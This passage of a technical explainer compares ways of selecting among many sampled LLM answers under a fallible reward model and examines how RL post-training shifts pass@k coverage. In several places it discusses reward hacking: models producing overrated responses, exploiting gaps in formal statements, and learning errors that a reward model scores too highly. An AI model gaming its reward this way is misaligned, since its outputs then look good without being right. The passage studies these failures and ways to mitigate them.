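where ε_opt is the reward model's error on the best answer. No selector can guarantee a better rate under these assumptions. Best-of-N can reach the same rate here if N is close to ideal, but Best-of-Majority keeps its guarantee as N grows. If the user may submit k answers and counts only the best, the second term falls by a factor of √k.

In the earlier three-response example, the "flashy" response had a probability of 1/2,000 and the right one 1/16. At C = 16 the filter's threshold is 4.7%, so with a few thousand samples it removes the flashy response and keeps the right one.

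Di and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on AIME competition problems, varying the number of samples, N, from 100 to 2,000. Best-of-N tended to get worse as N increased, and majority voting performed poorly throughout. Best-of-Majority did better than both from 200 samples upward, but only matched best-of-N with a smaller Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K. Frequency filters such as Best-of-Majority also need answers that can repeat. Di and colleagues grouped mathematically equivalent answers, but there is no obvious way to do this for essays, where no two samples are the same.

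### Selectors that soften or adapt the choice

Soft best-of-N works on any kind of text. It draws N responses and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(β·r̂). Here a larger β makes the choice more aggressive, the opposite of β in InferenceTimePessimism. With scores between 0 and 1, no response becomes more than

N / (1 + (N − 1)·e^(−β))

times as likely as under the base policy. At β = 3 this limit is about 20, however large N is. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that the log of the same expression bounds the KL divergence from the base policy. They also bound the regret, and find in both theory and experiments that smoothing reduces reward hacking, especially when the reward model is poor.

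*Best-of-Tails* chooses how cautious to be for each prompt. It first looks at how the top scores are spread. If r₁ is the highest of the N scores, r₂ the next and so on, it computes

κ = average of log((1 − r_(K+1))/(1 − r_i)) over the top K scores, with K about √N.

A large κ indicates that many responses score close to the maximum, which the paper calls a heavy tail, and a small κ that such scores are rare. The method then sets α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is the median κ over all prompts, and picks a candidate at random with weights

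(1 + (α − 1)·r̂/τ)^(1/(α − 1)).

When α is near 1, these are the exponential weights of soft best-of-N with β = 1/τ. When α = 2, the weights rise linearly with the score. For τ = 0.1, a response that scores 0.9 gets 7.4 times the weight of one that scores 0.7 when α is near 1, but only 1.25 times the weight when α = 2.

The supporting theory is weaker than for Best-of-Majority. The paper derives approximate upper bounds on part of the regret for very small κ, where they favour aggressive selection, and for very large κ, where they favour caution. The formula between those extremes is a heuristic, and the estimate of κ can be noisy with fewer than 50 samples. More fundamentally, κ depends only on the scores, so it can be the same for a prompt with many excellent responses as for one with many overrated responses, although only the overrated responses call for caution.

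In the experiments, three small models answered GSM8K, MMLU and MATH questions, with up to 1,024 samples and the same four reward models that Huang and colleagues used. Best-of-N and soft best-of-N often lost accuracy at large N, while the pessimistic selector stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails avoided both problems in many of the combinations and matched the better alternative in others. However, the pessimistic selector may have been at a disadvantage, because in the paper's formulas its weights rise linearly from zero or one, without the cut-off that excludes low-scoring responses in InferenceTimePessimism. For the five scores used earlier to illustrate that algorithm, which range from 0.2 to 0.9, these weights give the top response at most a third of the probability, whereas with the cut-off it gets all of the probability when β is small.

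### The same scores with a different right answer

These selectors make different bets about which scores to trust. Consider a problem with these answers:

| Answer | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0.90 |
| B | 30% | 0.50 |
| D | 0.2% | 0.99 |
| Many others, each very rare | 49.8% in total | 0.30 |

The next table gives the probability of returning the right answer with 1,000 samples, first if A is right, then if D is right. The InferenceTimePessimism row uses the method's exact target distribution.

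| Selector | If A is right | If D is right |
|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 20% | 0.2% |
| Majority voting | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Voting weighted by score | 97% | almost 0 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 14% | 86% |
| Soft best-of-N, β = 10 | 94% | 2% |
| InferenceTimePessimism, β = 0.05 | 99% | 1% |
| Best-of-Majority, α = 5% | almost 100% | almost 0 |
| Best-of-Tails, α = 1.5, very small τ | 57% | 0.7% |

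The samples and scores are identical in both columns, so no selector that uses only those can be reliable in both cases. The cautious methods treat a rare answer with a very high score as probably a mistake. This protects them from reward hacking, but it also makes them reject rare correct answers. Best-of-Majority, for example, used a threshold of 0.5% in most of its experiments. An answer with p = 0.001 will almost never pass that filter at large N, even though 5,000 samples would include it more than 99% of the time.

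With a fallible reward model, having the right answer among the samples isn't enough. Either the answer must be common enough to stand out from the reward model's rare mistakes, or the engineer needs separate evidence that very high scores are trustworthy. Best-of-N at large N seems sensible only with that evidence.

### Checkers that almost never err

A formal proof checker provides that evidence. It checks every step, so F is close to zero and the ceiling is close to 100%. Stroebl and colleagues treat such checkers as free of false positives. The selector can keep drawing samples until the checker accepts a proof, so one correct proof is enough even among a million failed attempts.

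Such a checker can still reject correct proofs, for example by running out of time. If it accepts only half of them, the selector needs about twice as many samples. More sampling fails only if the checker rejects every correct proof the model can write, and Stroebl and colleagues say it is unclear whether that happens in practice.

In the FrontierMath Erdős attempts described earlier, the formal checker accepted none of GPT-6 Astra's 172 attempts on 56 of the conjectures. If each of these attempts had produced a wrong proof, a judge that accepts 5% of wrong proofs would have accepted about nine, more than the five conjectures the model resolved.

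In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to produce a computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The agents cooperated, so they were not independent samples, and we can't use the result to estimate p, the chance that a single sample is good.

A formal checker only confirms that a proof proves the formal statement. If the person who wrote the statement left out a condition, a valid proof may settle an easier question than the one intended. More sampling raises the chance that the model finds this unintended shortcut. Someone therefore has to check the statement, but only once per problem, however many proofs the model writes. Checking software in a similar way requires a precise description of what the program should do, which is often hard to write. Nobody knows how to write such a description for an essay or medical advice, so the selector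 has to rely on fallible scores.

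## How later training changes the model's coverage

Candidates usually come from a model trained further after pre-training, so the base policy in the earlier guarantees is this further-trained model. Its coverage can be better or worse than the pre-trained model's. Below, the "starting model" is the model before reinforcement learning, and the "trained model" is the model after it.

The most disputed case is reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The model samples several responses to each training problem, a program checks the answers, and an update makes the correct responses more likely. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the size of the update depends on how far a response's reward is above or below the average for all responses sampled for that problem. Researchers agree that this training usually raises pass@1, but disagree about whether the trained model can solve problems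 that the starting model couldn't solve even with many samples.

### The starting model catches up at large k

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their starting models on mathematics, code and visual problems, using up to 1,024 samples per problem. The trained models had higher coverage with one sample per problem, but the starting models overtook them once the number of samples reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 points with 128 samples.

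They also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in test pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came later. Over those later steps, pass@1 rose much more on the training problems than on the test problems, so the model was probably overfitting.

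A trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, while its starting model solved 23, including the same 19. The starting model's lead doesn't seem to come from lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues removed problems that were easy to guess, read the solutions to the hardest remaining ones, and found that the starting model had sound reasoning on five of six. Sampling the trained model at a higher temperature didn't close the gap.

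Their results are more mixed than their conclusion. Of the six training algorithms they compared, three produced models with a higher pass@256 than the starting model on the test problems, and all six did on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. These differences were at most 1.2 points. Moderate training barely changed coverage in that experiment, and only the longer GRPO run clearly reduced it.

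The crossover can also come at a small k. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained three small models with GRPO on school-level word problems. In 15 of 18 comparisons, the trained model had lower pass@k than its starting model at both k = 16 and k = 32. Evolution strategies, which make random changes to the model's weights and move towards the changes that score well, raised average pass@1, pass@16 and pass@32, but raised pass@1 less than GRPO did.

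### Training that reaches new problems

If every response in a GRPO group fails, each response's reward equals the group average, so the problem contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get around this with solutions from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they sampled every problem 256 times, picked 20 near the limit of what the model could solve, fine-tuned the model on the teacher's worked solutions, and then ran GRPO. Average pass@256 across five models rose by 9.8 points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary reinforcement learning. Of 538 cases that the starting models had failed within 256 samples, 226 became solvable, while 38 previously solvable cases were lost.

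This doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, who also found that learning from a stronger model's solutions expands coverage. The starting scores also look too low. Qwen2.5-7B got 17.7% on MATH500 here but 34.5% in the other study. A limit on response length or a strict answer format could have lowered the scores. If so, some of the "new" problems may have needed only a better-formatted answer. For one model, Cai and colleagues also list 86 unsolved problems, but its pass@256 scores imply 53.

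*AuXSpec* (2026) is a stronger counterexample because the gain came from reinforcement learning itself. It used reinforcement learning to train a fine-tuned 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications of programs.

| | Yue and colleagues | *AuXSpec* |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Pre-trained, 7B | Fine-tuned on the task, 27B |
| Test problems | 821 in mathematics | About 300 specifications |
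| pass@256 before training | 69.1% | 85.7% |
| pass@256 after training | 63.9% | 96.3% |

With 256 samples per problem, the trained model solved 33 specification problems that the starting model missed, while the reverse was true of only one. The trained model did better with eight samples (88.2%) than the starting model did with 256. Its lead shrank from 13.0 points at 128 samples to 10.6 at 256, so the starting model might still catch up with many more samples. A problem it fails 256 times could have a success rate as high as 1.2%. But an engineer limited to 256 samples would be better off with the trained model.

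The two results may differ because the starting models had different abilities. Qu distinguishes tasks where the model produces full solutions often enough to reinforce from tasks where it can do each step but rarely combines them. In experiments on artificial tasks, small models that had mastered every step still failed to improve with reinforcement learning when they never sampled a complete solution. A modest number of worked examples that combined the steps was enough for reinforcement learning to produce large gains.

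*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar threshold in models rewarded only for producing one exact sentence. A model that started with a probability of about 3.5% learned to produce it after a plateau of 40 steps, and one that started at about 0.5% never did. The paper also reports that rewards for partial progress can teach behaviour the starting model almost never shows. So reinforcement learning seems able to add something new, but with all-or-nothing rewards it needs some successes to learn from.

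### How reward can rise while the best response disappears

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang et al.) proves that training can destroy good coverage even without sampling noise. The proof considers REINFORCE, the simple method behind GRPO, on a single prompt. The starting model gives the best response a probability p of at least 1/6. Before the model gets within ε of the maximum reward, p must fall so low that 1/p is exponential in 1/√ε. The number of training steps needed grows at least as fast.

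A small example shows the mechanism. The best response has probability 1/6 and reward 1, a decent one has probability 1/2 and reward 0.95, and the remaining third is spread over a huge number of worthless responses. The average reward is 0.64. REINFORCE raises each response's logit, the internal score behind its probability, in proportion to

probability × (reward − average reward).

The first update to each response's score is proportional to its probability times how far its reward is above average, which is 0.06 for the best response and 0.15 for the decent one. The decent response gains faster because it is more common, and since probabilities must add up to 1, it takes probability from the best response as well as from the worthless ones. With small steps, the average reward climbs towards 0.95 while the best response's probability falls from 1 in 6 to about 1 in 58 million. By then,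 its updates are extremely small because its probability is so low and its reward is only 0.05 above average. At a learning rate of 0.2, recovery takes billions of steps. Drawing 26 responses from the starting model and selecting one with a perfect reward model would have returned the best response 99% of the time.

Adding a KL penalty towards the starting model does not fix the problem, because the theorem holds for every strength of penalty. The ideal policy under this penalty is the KL target described earlier. The penalty's weight β must be about 0.012 for that policy to make the best response 19 times as common as the decent one. A penalty that weak does little until coverage is already very poor, and a stronger one keeps the model too close to the starting model.

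Huang and colleagues instead reset the reference policy, the model from which the penalty measures distance, to the latest version after each round. In the example, one exact round at β = 1 raises the best response from 16.7% to 21.8%, and 81 rounds give the same 19-to-1 ratio as a single round at β = 0.012. Each round is a small, manageable change, and the best response never becomes rarer. If each round comes close enough to its ideal policy, they prove that after T rounds

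regret ≤ β · log(2C)/T,

where C is the starting model's average of 1/p over prompts. On most prompts, a best response also stays at least half as likely as it was at the start.

The theorem's conditions are demanding. For C = 6 and 81 rounds, it requires a KL divergence of at most about 7 × 10^(−8) from each round's ideal policy, and "most prompts" means at least 78%. The guarantees for complete algorithms also assume that the model only reweights fixed features and that the reward depends linearly on them. But resets already have some practical support. Huang and colleagues note that ProRL, a method for long reinforcement learning runs, uses resets because the penalty for moving away from a fixed reference can come to dominate training.

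### Losses on right-or-wrong tasks

That collapse requires a response that is almost as good as the best one. If rewards are either 0 or 1, the average reward on a single prompt is p, so exact training that raises the reward also raises p. The losses that Yue and colleagues measured must therefore have another cause, such as interference between prompts or the small number of responses sampled for each update.

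*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) analyses interference using a theory in which the model has a fixed set of strategies and uses them in the same proportions on every prompt. Suppose strategy A solves 90% of the prompts and strategy B solves the other 10%, with no overlap. The starting model uses A 60% of the time, and training raises that to 99%.

| k | Starting model, pass@k | Trained model, pass@k |
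|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 89% |
| 2 | 82% | 90% |
| 3 | 92% | 90% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 91% |
| 100 | 100% | 96% |

Liu proves that if each strategy is the only one that solves some prompts, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one prompt. The starting model has the higher pass@k at large k if only strategies with below-average success can solve its hardest prompts. The example meets both conditions. If training in the example must keep at least half of the starting success rate on every prompt, the best it can do is use A 80% of the time, which gives a pass@1 of 74% and a pass@10 of 98.9%. If the success rate can't fall on any prompt, pass@1 can't rise.

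One exception is when a strategy is at least as good as the others on every prompt, so using it more does no harm. A strategy nearly as good as each specialist can have the same effect. The biggest limitation is the assumption of fixed proportions. A real model could learn to recognize which prompts need B and use it there, which would raise pass@1 without any loss. Liu's conclusion that reinforcement "cannot widen the reasoning frontier" therefore applies to the mathematical model, and *AuXSpec* suggests that it doesn't hold for every real one.

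*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* looks at small groups of responses instead, and predicts losses mainly on "boundary" prompts, where the starting model's p is roughly between 0.2% and 10%. At p = 1%, a group of eight responses contains no correct one 92% of the time. The prompt then gives no signal to protect its rare correct responses, while updates from other prompts keep changing the same weights. The proposed fix draws eight responses from the starting model for each prompt. If none is correct, training on that prompt only keeps the model close to the starting model.

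The paper reports that this raised pass@256 from 68.3% to 73.0% and cut the number of lost boundary prompts from 654 to 91. There are two reasons to be cautious about these figures. The paper also gives GRPO's losses over all prompts as 201, which is fewer than the 654 on boundary prompts alone. And on two benchmarks, its pass@1 and pass@256 scores for the starting model and the first GRPO run exactly match those of Yue and colleagues, although it describes 1,000 updates and their matching run had 150 steps. The arithmetic about small groups is sound, but the size of the benefit needs to be tested separately.

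Larger groups are another remedy. At p = 1%, a group of 256 responses contains no correct response only 8% of the time. *BroRL* (2025) shows that unsampled responses can lower the total probability of correct ones, and that this effect shrinks as groups grow. In its simulator, large groups eliminated these drops. When Yue and colleagues increased the group size from eight responses to 32, pass@128 improved, but the starting model still overtook the trained one.

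### Preserving coverage before reinforcement learning

Coverage can also shrink during supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on worked examples and often precedes reinforcement learning. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps raising the probability of every example, including those the model already produces easily. TailSFT, a method from Malladi and colleagues, skips the examples whose loss has fallen most since the start, so that training concentrates on the rest.

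On OLMo-3 7B, TailSFT gave a higher pass@16 than ordinary fine-tuning in 15 of 18 combinations of training data and benchmark, with mixed effects on pass@1. The largest gain was on predicting a program's output, from 24.2% to 41.0%. The largest loss was 2.7 points. Malladi and colleagues then ran the same GRPO training from both kinds of checkpoint. For one set of coding examples, the results on short programming tasks were:

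| Fine-tuning method | pass@1 before GRPO | pass@16 before | pass@1 after | pass@16 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.0% | 74.7% | 69.6% | 75.9% |
| TailSFT | 51.4% | 78.8% | 73.5% | 78.7% |

The TailSFT checkpoint had a lower pass@1 than the ordinary checkpoint before reinforcement learning and a higher one afterwards. In all five such comparisons, TailSFT's final pass@1 was higher, by 1.2 to 3.9 points. GRPO barely changed pass@16 here, but on hard MATH problems it raised the ordinary checkpoint's pass@16 from 66% to 84%. Sixteen samples are too few to show whether the starting model would outperform the GRPO-trained model if both were given more samples.

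To predict when TailSFT will help, Malladi and colleagues compare the starting model with the same model after one ordinary fine-tuning run. They add up the estimated losses and the estimated gains in pass@16 on problems that the starting model solves sometimes but not almost always. In the 11 combinations where losses exceeded gains, TailSFT improved coverage in ten and left it about the same in one. It also helped in several of the other combinations, so TailSFT can help even when losses don't exceed gains.

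### Which checkpoint to sample from

The best checkpoint depends on both the number of samples, N, and the selector. Suppose a starting model's chance of solving a problem in one sample, p, is 0.1 on 60% of problems, 0.01 on another 10% and zero on the rest. Training raises p to 0.6 on the first group but lowers it to zero on the second. With a perfect checker and ten samples, the trained model solves 60% of problems and the starting model solves 40%. The starting model overtakes the trained model at N = 30, and with 500 samples it solves 70%.

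An imperfect checker can reverse that order again. In the next table, the limit is 500 samples, the checker accepts 90% of correct answers, and the selector returns the first answer the checker accepts.

| Wrong answers accepted | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 70% | 60% |
| 1% | 59% | 60% |
| 5% | 42% | 58% |

In the last row, the starting model can still produce more correct answers, but it also produces many more wrong ones that the checker might accept. The trained checkpoint is usually the better choice when N is small or the reward model is fallible. The starting model, or an earlier checkpoint from the same run, is most useful when N is large and a formal proof checker selects the output. In Yue and colleagues' run, the checkpoint at step 150 had most of the gain in test pass@1 and had lost less than a point of pass@256.

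An engineer with a reliable checker can use both models. In the example, the engineer could draw ten samples from the trained model and, if the checker accepts none, up to 490 from the starting model. This solves about 70% of problems and uses far fewer samples on the easier ones.

Published crossover points are a poor guide to a new task because they range from k = 16 or lower to above k = 256. It is safer to run the planned selector on the planned number of samples, N, from each checkpoint and have a trusted grader judge the selected outputs. This also works for essays and other open-ended responses. The grader should be independent of the reward model used in training, because the trained model may have learned to make mistakes that the reward model scores too highly.
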